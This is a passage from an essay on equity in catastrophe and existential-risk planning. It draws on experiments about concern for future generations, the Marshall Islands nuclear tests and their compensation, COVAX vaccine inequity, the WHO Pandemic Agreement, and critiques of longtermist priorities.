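In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott of the University of Newcastle upon Tyne tested how people respond to Keeney's conflict between spreading risk evenly and avoiding many deaths at once. Respondents chose between the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N people and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of the N people. The expected number of deaths was one under both options, but several people could die only under the second. A majority preferred the certain loss of one life.

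This shows that most respondents disliked the chance of several deaths, but not that they would sacrifice fairness to avoid it. Nobody knew who the victim would be, and if everyone was equally likely to be that victim, each person had a risk of 1/N under both options. A better test of the conflict would name a particular person as the certain victim, such as the worker who lives nearest the plant.

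Other experiments cast doubt on whether people generally dislike uncertain death tolls. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease that would kill 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain outcome. A planner who wanted to follow public opinion on catastrophes would have to justify choosing one description over the other.

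Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that people consider who dies as well as how many. Their judgments of fairness depended both on whether everyone had equal chances beforehand and on how the deaths were distributed afterwards. This supports the planners discussed earlier who count fairness separately from the death toll.

### Voting for people who come later

Some researchers have given people real money and watched what they did with it, instead of surveying their opinions. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an online experiment called the Intergenerational Goods Game. Each group of five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take between 0 and 20. If the group's total stayed within a set limit, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, later groups got nothing. Later players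 could not repay or punish earlier ones, so a selfish person had no reason to leave anything.

When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most of the damage came from a minority who took far more than their share. Suppose the limit is 50 units. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the group takes 60 and the next generation gets nothing.

In another version, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median vote. The groups then consistently preserved the pool. In the example, the votes would be 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, so the median is 10 and the group takes 50. Voting restrains the greedy player and reassures people who will leave something for later players only if others do the same.

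The vote had to bind everyone. If three people in the example accept a limit of 10 each but the other two still take 20 each, the group takes 70. This problem is familiar from agreements to prevent global catastrophes, since the states with the most reason to ignore an agreement are often the ones that refuse to join.

Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that most people had voted altruistically. On the blog Practical Ethics, the team left open whether the vote made people feel more responsible or only gave confidence to those who already did. Either way, voting gave later players no rights, and they were safe only because most voters cared about them. If three of the five had voted for 20, the median would have been 20 and the pool would have been used up.

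Self-interest can also help later players. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) told some participants that they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These people left more for the next generation, but not when the researchers also played recordings of people chatting. The team suggests that the sounds made the group seem larger and any personal benefit less likely. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but if a background recording can cancel the effect, planners shouldn't rely on it.

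### Speaking for the future and choosing behind a veil

In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three students chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. In some groups, one student had the task of speaking for future generations. About 60 per cent of participants in those groups chose to leave more for later groups, compared with 28 per cent in the other groups.

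The spokesperson was a student who had nothing to lose by playing the part well. The task also made the researchers' interests fairly obvious, and some participants may have wanted to please them. Even so, the result suggests that merely requiring someone to raise the interests of absent people can change a group's decision. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes related field experiments with the general public in Bangladesh, in which rural groups acted more sustainably than urban ones. The effect of a spokesperson may therefore depend on who else is in the group.

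Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) used a different procedure, based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance. They first asked participants what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected by a decision, then asked them the same moral question in its ordinary form. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, this exercise made people more willing to choose the option that did the most good overall.

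In one experiment, participants chose whether a real donation would go to an American charity or a more effective one in India. Those who had imagined that they might be any of the patients were more likely to choose the Indian charity, which would help more of them. This exercise widened concern beyond national borders, though the decision was small and the money was not the participants' own.

It is less clear how to apply the veil to existential risk. The experiments didn't involve future generations, and they don't show whether people should adopt the veil, only what happens when they do. A person who imagines being anyone affected by extinction must first decide whether to include people who might never exist. Moreno's objection to making present people choose as if they might be born at any time would also apply.

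### Compatriots, foreigners and distant centuries

In a 2021 study by Angelo Romano and colleagues, 18,411 people in 42 countries played a two-player game in which each player gained by keeping money, but both did better if both gave it away. People gave more to partners from their own country than to foreigners or to people whose nationality they didn't know, and this bias was about equally strong in every country. This suggests that a national plan for sharing scarce food would face some favouritism toward compatriots in any country, but it doesn't suggest that people care nothing for foreigners.

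More recent surveys are more encouraging. In 2025, Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch reported on a survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries. Majorities supported a global tax on the very rich to help poor countries develop, even in rich countries that would pay the most. But few respondents would have had to pay the tax themselves, so it was a much easier test of concern for strangers abroad than rationing bread at home to feed them would be.

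Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed representative samples in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China for *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, and most people said they cared about future generations. The researchers point out that weak action on climate change might reflect doubt about whether policies work rather than indifference to the people who will benefit.

The Institute for Futures Studies asked people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten proposed institutions for future generations. The more popular ones included expert councils, a requirement that legislators debate how new laws would affect future people, and a right to sue governments that neglect future generations. Lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular, so people seem more willing to have others protect future generations than to extend the vote to younger people.

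Two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total, described in The Conversation (2026), tried to measure how far into the future moral concern extends. Participants saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and marked those they thought deserved moral concern. On average they went about 28 generations ahead, or 700 years. A separate group guessed that the average American would stop at 21. People also thought elected officials should consider about 17 generations, but assumed other Americans would say 13.

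These averages may not show how far a typical participant's concern extends. If half of the participants marked 50 generations and the other half marked six, the average would also be 28, though nobody's concern would stop there. The list itself may have encouraged high answers, and participants gave up nothing by marking more generations. Having "at least some" concern for people in 700 years also doesn't mean giving them equal weight. The gap between people's own views and their guesses about others' views is more useful, because people who wrongly think they are alone in their concern may not speak up for long-term policies.

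### What these answers can and can't decide

Participants in experiments give up little to help future people. In the game with a limit of 50 units, a person who cooperates gives up at most ten. Shulman and Thornley's programme could cost about $1,200 per American over a decade, and even that is a small sacrifice compared with sending away food during a famine. The laboratory results don't show whether people would be less generous when they have to give up more, or more generous when the danger is real and they can see who needs help.

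The later "generations" in these games are also existing people who play later, and they lose only a payment if earlier players are greedy. This makes the games reasonable models of how people share a resource over time, but poor models of extinction, which would prevent later people from existing.

Many of the samples are narrow as well. Kamijo's participants were students, and both Schubert's and Coleman's teams recruited most of theirs through an online research platform. Coleman's team excluded 59 of its 202 Chinese recruits because they failed an attention check. Graham's random sample avoids much of this problem, but it was all British, and only about half of the people the interviewers approached took part.

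Bigger and better samples would not show whether the majority was right. Cropper and her co-authors found it comforting that the public seemed to agree with government economists who discount future lives. But the survey took place in the early 1990s, and the future people whose lives respondents discounted could not take part. It would be just as odd to decide how much a death in a poor country matters by surveying only citizens of rich countries.

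Public attitudes still matter for other reasons. In a democracy, a programme that most voters reject is unlikely to last, and Shulman and Thornley's proposal for refuges depends on what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of later generations. Philosophers can also use surveys to check whether an intuition they rely on is widely shared. If most people disagree with Parfit about extinction, his conclusion isn't common sense, but anyone who wants to reject it still has to answer the reasons he gave, since he never relied on its being common sense.

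## The record of nuclear testing and pandemic vaccines

History can show how governments treat strangers when lives are at stake, which experiments can't. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, exposing the islanders to the danger first. In 2021 people in poor countries were the last to get Covid-19 vaccines, despite a scheme that promised to serve everyone.

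### "For the good of mankind"

One Sunday in February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, met the people of Bikini Atoll after church. He compared them to the children of Israel and asked them to leave for a while so that the United States could test bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". Their leader, Juda, replied that they would go, believing that everything was in the hands of God.

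The Bikini islanders' agreement to leave was barely consent, because President Truman had approved the plan a month earlier, the man asking was a military governor, and the islanders thought the move was temporary. The navy took all 167 of them to Rongerik, a much smaller atoll where they nearly starved, and later to Kili, an island without a lagoon to fish in. Some families went home in the 1970s after American officials declared Bikini safe, but had to leave again in 1978 because they were taking in too much radioactive caesium from local food.

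Nobody asked the people on the other atolls. Simon, Bouville and colleagues report in *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* that the 66 tests had a total yield of about 100 megatons, roughly 100 times that of all the atmospheric tests in Nevada. Twenty of them dropped measurable fallout on inhabited atolls. The worst was Bravo, a 15-megaton bomb that exploded on 1 March 1954. Its designers had expected about 6 megatons, and the wind carried the fallout east instead of out to sea. The navy did not move the people of Rongelap away before Bravo, though it had done so in 1946 before testing two bombs that were each less than a five-hundredth as powerful.

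The fallout reached 64 people on Rongelap, 18 members of the same community on nearby Ailinginae, 157 people on Utrik and 28 American weather observers on Rongerik. The navy evacuated the Americans first, a day before the people of Rongelap.

That April, a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations, which had made the United States the islands' trustee. They asked the Americans to end the tests or, if the tests were necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, to move people to safety first and set aside money for what those people would lose. These terms were reasonable even if everything Wyatt had said was true. The tests continued, and twelve of the twenty tests that dropped measurable fallout on inhabited atolls took place after the petition.

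### Doses and cancers

Simon and his co-authors worked out the doses from soil measurements and from urine samples doctors had collected about two weeks after Bravo. The thyroid received the most radiation because it absorbs radioactive iodine. In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout*, Land, Bouville and colleagues then estimated what share of each group's cancers came from the fallout. Doses in the table are in milligrays, a measure of the energy that tissue absorbs.

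| Group | Average adult thyroid dose | Share of cancers due to fallout | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap and Ailinginae (82 people) | 5,900* | 55% | 28–69% |
| Utrik (157 people) | 890 | 10% | 2.4–22% |
| Middle atolls | 130 | 2.2% | 0.5–4.8% |
| Southern atolls | 30 | 0.8% | 0.2–1.8% |

*This average also includes the American observers on Rongerik.

Infants on Rongelap received about 23,000 milligrays. Among the nearly 25,000 Marshallese alive at some point between 1948 and 1970, the researchers expect the fallout to cause about 170 cancers beyond the roughly 10,600 that would have occurred anyway. The fallout could cause as few as 44 cancers or as many as 380.

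These figures are projections. The islands had no reliable cancer records, so Land and his co-authors applied risk estimates that came mainly from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They took the normal cancer rate from American data and adjusted it using the rates among native Hawaiians. For *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (2007), Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues instead screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. But screening also finds small tumours that might never have caused trouble, and a doctor can't tell by looking at a tumour whether fallout caused it.

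The total of 170 cancers does not show how unevenly the harm fell. On Rongelap and Ailinginae, more than half of all cancers came from the bombs. The total also leaves out burned skin, benign thyroid disease and the loss of home. The people of Bikini received fairly low doses because they were living on Kili, but they lost their whole atoll. A planner who looked only at the total might therefore consider the harm modest compared with the benefit to national security.

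### Compensation awarded and compensation paid

In 1986, when the Marshall Islands became a sovereign state in free association with the United States, the US government provided a $150 million fund in full settlement of all claims from its nuclear tests there. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then decided how much people were owed.

| Type of claim | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | About $96 million | About $73 million |
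| Damage to land | About $2.2 billion | Less than $4 million |

The fund, which had also paid the four worst-affected atolls about $184 million over fifteen years, ran out of money. The United States says it has spent more than $600 million in all, including medical care and clean-up. American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits because of the 1986 settlement, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2010. Under a renewed agreement in 2024, the United States promised a $700 million trust fund that can help the affected atolls, but the agreement didn't reopen the old claims.

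The illness awards were generous in not requiring proof that fallout was the cause. The tribunal paid anyone who had lived in the islands during the tests and later developed a listed illness. On the southern atolls, fallout probably caused fewer than one cancer in 100, so most recipients there would have fallen ill anyway. The rule was still fair, because nobody could tell whose illness fallout had caused, and the government that set off the bombs should bear the cost of that uncertainty.

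Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada tests fared better than the Marshallese. A 1990 law gave those with listed cancers $50,000 each, and when the scheme ran short of money, Congress added more. The government could easily have afforded to pay the tribunal's awards to the Marshallese in full, which would have cost each American about $7. The awards total less than 0.05 per cent of the $5.5 trillion that the Brookings Institution estimated the United States spent on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996.

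If nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war, the islanders benefited like everyone else, though they had less to fear from such a war than people in New York or Moscow. According to *Interpretive policy analysis*, the 1986 agreement also lets Marshallese citizens live and work in the United States without a visa. But for most of the period from 1996 to 2020, a change in federal law kept these migrants out of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

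The best defence of choosing Bikini is that few people lived nearby. Exploding 100 megatons in Nevada would have endangered far more people, so a planner who wanted to minimise total harm could have chosen a remote atoll without any prejudice against its people. But a small population is also cheaper to move to safety and compensate properly.

### COVAX and the Fair Priority Model

In 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. They planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. In the first phase, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people. After that, countries facing greater danger would get priority.

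In *Science* that September, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected that an impartial scheme should respond to need from the start. Nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population, they argued, because some countries have far more patients than others. Their Fair Priority Model has three phases. In the first, vaccines go where each dose would prevent the most years of life lost to early death. In the second, how much the doses would reduce poverty and economic loss also counts. In the third, countries where the virus is spreading fastest get priority, until every country can stop transmission.

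Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and there are 1 million vaccine doses to share between them. In the first country, the virus is spreading fast, and every 500 doses would prevent a death. In the second, the virus is under control, and preventing a death would take 10,000 doses. Splitting the doses equally would save 1,050 lives, while sending them all to the first country would save 2,000.

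The model uses the same standard life expectancy for every country, so a death at 30 in Chad counts as the same number of lost years as a death at 30 in Japan, even though people in Japan live much longer on average. This avoids the mistake economists made when they put a lower price on deaths in poor countries.

Its practical problems are more serious. Many poor countries record only a small share of deaths, so a country where many people had died might appear to need little. A government that had controlled the virus through strict lockdowns could receive doses after one that had done nothing. COVAX also hoped that rich countries would join and pay for their doses, which they had little reason to do unless they were sure to receive some. That was a sensible argument for sharing doses by population, but it became much weaker once the rich countries bought their own supplies.

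### What happened when rich states bought first

Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020, before any major regulator had approved a vaccine, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had secured just over half of them. On 18 January 2021, the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses in total.

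COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, that February. A month later India restricted vaccine exports during a severe outbreak, which cut off the scheme's main supplier. COVAX did not ship its billionth dose until January 2022. The approximate figures below, from the research site Our World in Data, show the share of people who had received at least one dose.

| Date | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
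|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 50% | 1% |
| End of 2021 | 75% | 9% |
| End of 2022 | 80% | 25% |

In November 2021 Tedros said that countries worldwide were giving six times as many booster doses each day as low-income countries were giving first or second doses. Hoarding caused only part of the gap. Some low-income countries lacked freezers, syringes and health workers, and many people there didn't want the vaccine. But those problems can't explain the low vaccination rates in the first half of 2021, when most low-income countries had almost no doses to give.

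Some people who had helped test the vaccines also had to wait for them. South Africans took part in trials of several vaccines, yet in early 2021 their government paid $5.25 a dose for AstraZeneca's, more than twice what the European Union paid. Later that year, a South African factory was bottling Johnson & Johnson doses for export to Europe while most South Africans were still unvaccinated.

### How many deaths wider sharing could have prevented

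Two groups of modellers estimated how many deaths more equal sharing of COVID-19 vaccines would have prevented. Sam Moore and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, simulated the pandemic in 152 countries as if governments had shared the available doses according to population throughout 2021. They found that this would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths and nearly 300 million infections by the end of that year.

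The model gives rich countries fewer doses, so infections there would have risen. If those countries had also kept masks and limits on gatherings for longer, the number of deaths prevented could have reached 3.8 million. The results therefore depend heavily on how rich countries would have behaved with fewer vaccines. The model also assumes that poor countries could have used the extra doses quickly.

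Oliver Watson and colleagues, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022), fitted a model of Covid-19 transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, they concluded that vaccines had saved 19.8 million lives in their first year. The figure was 14.4 million when they used only officially reported deaths from the disease.

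They then modelled giving more doses to the countries that had fallen behind. About 157,000 more people would have lived if every country had met COVAX's target of 20 per cent coverage by the end of 2021, and about 600,000 if every country had met WHO's target of 40 per cent. The higher figure is still below Moore's estimate, partly because this model only brings countries up to a minimum, whereas Moore's shares doses equally from the start.

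Both models assume that people would otherwise have acted much as they did, although a government with fewer vaccines might have imposed another lockdown. Watson and colleagues' statistical ranges are too narrow because they don't cover that uncertainty, but only very large errors would bring the number of avoidable deaths close to zero.

### How much priority a state may give its own people

In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the bioethicists Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan argued that limited national partiality is part of justice. Citizens elect their government, pay for it and rely on it for protection, so a health minister who treated them exactly like people abroad would be failing at her job. Rich states also paid for much of the research and ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Those orders helped companies build factories that later supplied other countries,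 so a rich country's purchases did not always leave fewer doses for poor countries.

Differences in age strengthen this defence, at least for the first few months of vaccination. Covid-19 is hundreds of times more likely to kill an infected 80-year-old than an infected 25-year-old, and rich countries have many more old people. Vaccinating pensioners in Italy before students in Uganda could easily be impartial. It was much harder to justify vaccinating healthy American teenagers from May 2021, while nurses and old people in Africa were still unvaccinated.

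Emanuel and his co-authors also accepted limited national priority. A government could keep enough doses to hold the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. Beyond that point, it should release doses that could prevent serious harm elsewhere. If each case would otherwise lead to three more, and the vaccine blocks transmission completely, a country reaches that point when two-thirds of its people are immune.

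Because the vaccines were much better at preventing deaths than at stopping transmission, this limit would have let rich countries keep almost all their doses. In 2021 Emanuel and several colleagues proposed instead that a government may put its residents first until deaths fall to about the level of a bad flu season. This rule is better because it depends on how much danger people are in. Deaths in many rich countries were that low for at least part of the summer of 2021, when those countries could have sent most of their new doses abroad.

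### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, adopted a treaty meant to keep this from happening again. In the treaty's preamble (WHO, 2025), governments admit that inequities within and between countries held back timely and fair access to Covid-19 products.

Under Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests as they are made during a pandemic emergency, with a target of 20 per cent of its production. At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. This method of distribution is closer to the Fair Priority Model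 than to COVAX's first phase.

If every company had followed this rule with the 39 million doses that Tedros mentioned in January 2021, WHO would have had 7.8 million to distribute. Companies made about 11 billion doses in all of 2021, so WHO's share for the year would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered. If companies had provided only the guaranteed 10 per cent, WHO would have had 1.1 billion doses, only slightly more than COVAX delivered. About half of humanity lives in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so even 20 per cent is well short of an equal share for them.

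The word "participating" creates a bigger gap. The treaty leaves its definition to an annex, and a company that does not participate would owe WHO nothing. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* (2025) reported that the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final talks and would not be bound by the treaty.

The duties on governments are weaker still. Governments must "consider" setting aside part of what they buy for countries in difficulty, and they "should avoid" stockpiling far more than they need. Companies would share their technology only by mutual agreement, which the treaty defines as sharing it willingly. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), technology sharing was the last issue in dispute in the negotiations, after some countries pressed for stronger obligations. The treaty does have a provision for governments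 to promote trial participants' access to new products, which might have helped the South African volunteers.

### The unfinished annex

The supply promises depend on the annex, which will set out the terms of an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and companies that used them would share the resulting products.

Poor countries have good reason to want both sides of this exchange in writing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians probably couldn't afford. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning travellers from the region. Withholding samples endangers everyone, including the withholding country's own people. But it is one of the few ways a poor country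 can put pressure on rich ones, and it is unreasonable to expect poor countries to give that up for a promise they can't enforce.

Countries are still arguing about this. According to the Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* (2026), developed countries wanted fast and sometimes anonymous access to samples and data, and resisted making every user sign an enforceable contract with WHO. Developing countries wanted those contracts and mandatory user registration. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access* (2026) reported that they asked for another year, with the option of an earlier special session.

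In September, WHO member states were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the campaign group Third World Network. After a two-week meeting that ended on 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, with three more rounds of talks planned for January, February and March.

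As of December 2026, the annex remains unfinished and no country has ratified the treaty. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it will take effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. In the resolution adopting the treaty, the Assembly asked states to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic begins before then, but states could already share vaccines voluntarily in 2021.

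### Larger catastrophes

Historians and ethicists study these two cases largely because they went badly, so the cases can't show how often powerful states neglect the people they claim to protect. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and people in poor countries gained the most from it. Still, the two failures show that neglect can happen even when a state has a legal duty to those people, as the United States did in the Marshall Islands, or when governments have promised fairness in advance, as many did with COVAX.

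It is also hard to know whether rich countries would share more or less in a worse disaster. Once vaccines had protected most of their old people, they could live with a virus that was still spreading elsewhere. They might share more if the disease could wipe out humanity, since a single uncontrolled outbreak abroad would threaten everyone. But fear could just as easily make them close their borders and keep all their supplies for themselves.

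The standard based on a bad flu season seems demanding in a pandemic like Covid-19, but it would require almost nothing of rich countries in the early months of a much deadlier one. If a new disease killed one in ten unvaccinated people, a rich country could keep its doses until it had vaccinated nearly everyone, because until then its death rate would be far above that of any flu season. A requirement to share a fixed portion of production, like the treaty's 20 per cent, would still apply, provided that governments let the doses leave the country.

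The Bravo test is a more direct warning about new technologies. Some of the world's best physicists designed the bomb, and it was two and a half times as powerful as they expected. The mistake severely harmed only hundreds of people, and slightly harmed thousands, because most of the fallout landed in the ocean. The harm from an equally large mistake with an engineered virus might spread beyond one group of islands, and evacuating the neighbours would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

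## Existential-risk proposals: whom they leave out and how to redesign them

Commodore Wyatt told the people of Bikini that the bomb tests were for the good of mankind. Existential-risk researchers make the same appeal. They have no military power, but a British prime minister and a UN Secretary-General have cited their ideas, so it is fair to ask whose good they have in mind.

### Whose ideals define the risk

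In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group has built its own ideals into the definition of existential risk. When they published the first version in 2021, both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for people to become, or give rise to, beings with much longer and richer lives.

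Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's 2013 article. He counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a billion years in which people lived as equals without damaging the planet but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90 per cent of whom were men.

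Defenders can reply that later definitions drop Bostrom's ideal. Toby Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential" and leaves open what that potential is. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what that potential is. Their objection is convincing for stagnation or world government, which some people would welcome, but much weaker for extinction, which they acknowledge would end almost everybody's plans. Cremer and Kemp also grant that an unpopular view can be true.

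Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual case for longtermism needs only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties may limit. They add that longtermists who mention vast numbers of digital minds are usually illustrating how much is at stake, not recommending that anyone create them. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies more to Bostrom's 2013 definition than to the field as a whole.

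They also complain that people who regard stagnation as a catastrophe rarely ask how to stop a dangerous technology. That complaint is out of date, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which was founded to reduce existential risks, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four questions. The two mainly scientific questions are what makes global catastrophes more likely and what makes extinction more likely. The two mainly ethical ones are how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are better or worse. Cremer and Kemp accept that the division can't be complete, because somebody still has to judge whether a protective measure is worth its dangers. But planners could easily adopt it in their reports. If a report gave the risks of extinction and of global catastrophe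 separately, readers could see that a refuge lowers only the risk of extinction, which they couldn't see from a single figure for "existential risk."

### Who causes the danger and who pays for safety

In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) writes that early work on catastrophic risk concentrated on individuals who might destroy the world by accident or out of malice. Later writers paid more attention to institutions, but Jones thinks they still tend to treat everybody as equally involved. Ord, for example, describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. Yet the United States produced about 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the whole of Africa about 3 per cent. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of humanity produced 52 per cent of emissions and the poorest half 7 per cent, so the average person in the richest tenth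 was responsible for about 37 times as much as the average person in the poorest half.

The remedies can be unfair too. Hydroelectric reservoirs have forced poor communities off their land, and turning crops into ethanol has raised food prices. Many developing countries spend over a tenth of government revenue on debt, leaving less for cleaner energy or sea walls. Investment treaties also let foreign companies bring claims against governments that restrict fossil fuels. Requiring every country to cut its emissions by the same percentage would impose very unequal burdens.

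Jones argues that ignoring justice is impractical as well as wrong, because rich countries' reluctance to help poor ones led to thirty years of disagreement over the climate. But exempting poorer countries also caused disagreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, which was one reason the United States never ratified it. Months before diplomats finished the text, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding poor ones. Jones herself notes that Kyoto's fixed list of industrialised countries came to look outdated as China and others grew. A better treaty would adjust each country's share automatically as its income and emissions changed.

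Any proposal should list who would pay, who would become safer and who would lose land or work, and its budget should include compensation for the last group from the start. Some writers might reasonably say that they classify risks by how they arise and never meant to assign blame, but the list is needed even when nobody is to blame. For an asteroid, it would show who has to pay for deflecting it and who lives where it will land if the mission goes wrong.

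### Planning with disabled people

*We Have to Include Everyone* (2023), by Sheri Wells-Jensen and SJ Beard, argues that disaster planners are mistaken to plan for rescuing disabled people without ever considering how they could help. Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once watched a theatre class make the same mistake while improvising scenes in which a house catches fire and one of the people inside is blind. In every scene somebody rescued the blind person, though in a real fire, smoke and a power cut might make that person the best guide in the building.

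A global catastrophe would make the mistake much bigger. By one rule of thumb, natural disasters injure about three people for each person they kill, and wars about nine. At those ratios, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might injure anywhere from a third of the survivors to all of them. The real ratios vary widely, but there might be few healthy people left to carry out a rebuilding plan that relied on them.

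Wells-Jensen and Beard recommend universal design, which means making equipment that as many people as possible can use. Controls that people can recognise by touch help a blind engineer, and help everyone else when the lights fail. Some jobs require good eyesight or strong arms, which is a reason to test people for those jobs but not to exclude everyone with a disability from the whole project.

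Their suggestions that disabled people might make better forecasters or adapt more easily to life in space are more speculative, and they offer little evidence beyond personal experience. The case for inclusion also shouldn't rest mainly on usefulness, because some people will never be useful in a disaster and still have as strong a claim to rescue as anyone.

### Saving lives in rich countries

A planner can give everyone's interests equal weight and still favour the rich. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, one of the founding texts of longtermism, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country may do more for later generations, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Other things being equal, he wrote, it seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country.

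Beckstead attributed the extra value of saving rich people's lives to what they might do for others, and didn't claim that their own lives matter more. Godwin gave the same reason for saving the archbishop. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres have cited Beckstead's passage as evidence that longtermism would direct help away from those who need it most.

Defenders of Beckstead's argument stress the words "other things being equal". Suppose saving a life is worth 1 for the person's own sake, and its later effects are worth another 2 in a poor country and 10 in a rich one, for totals of 3 and 11. American regulators may spend $11.8 million to prevent one death. At $4,000 per life, the same money could save 2,950 lives in a poor country, worth 8,850 in total. A donor who accepted Beckstead's whole argument should therefore still buy bednets, unless the later effects of saving a rich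 person's life were almost 900 times larger than in this example.

That reply doesn't help when saving either life would take the same resources. A government with one dose of vaccine left, or one place in a refuge, faces the comparison Beckstead made.

His factual assumption is also doubtful. The economist Alex Bell and colleagues found that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes, and that early test scores explained only a small part of the gap. A country's present output of inventions may therefore reflect who has had opportunities more than whose survival will matter to later generations. And if new technology causes most existential risk, as many longtermists believe, faster innovation might make the long-term future worse.

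Some longtermists would add that ordinary duties of fairness give way when enough is at stake. Schmidt and Barrett call this the stakes-sensitivity argument and note that it seems right in wars and natural disasters. But it can't justify ranking two patients by nationality, because nobody can foresee that saving one instead of the other will affect humanity's survival.

A better rule would let planners count a person's usefulness to others only when it helps meet the need that the resource is meant for. Hospitals, for example, don't normally rank patients by their value to society, but during the Covid-19 pandemic many gave nurses early vaccines because nurses were treating Covid patients. Under this rule, a doctor could receive a protective suit before a software engineer, but their jobs wouldn't give either of them priority for a heart transplant.

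### What refuges are for

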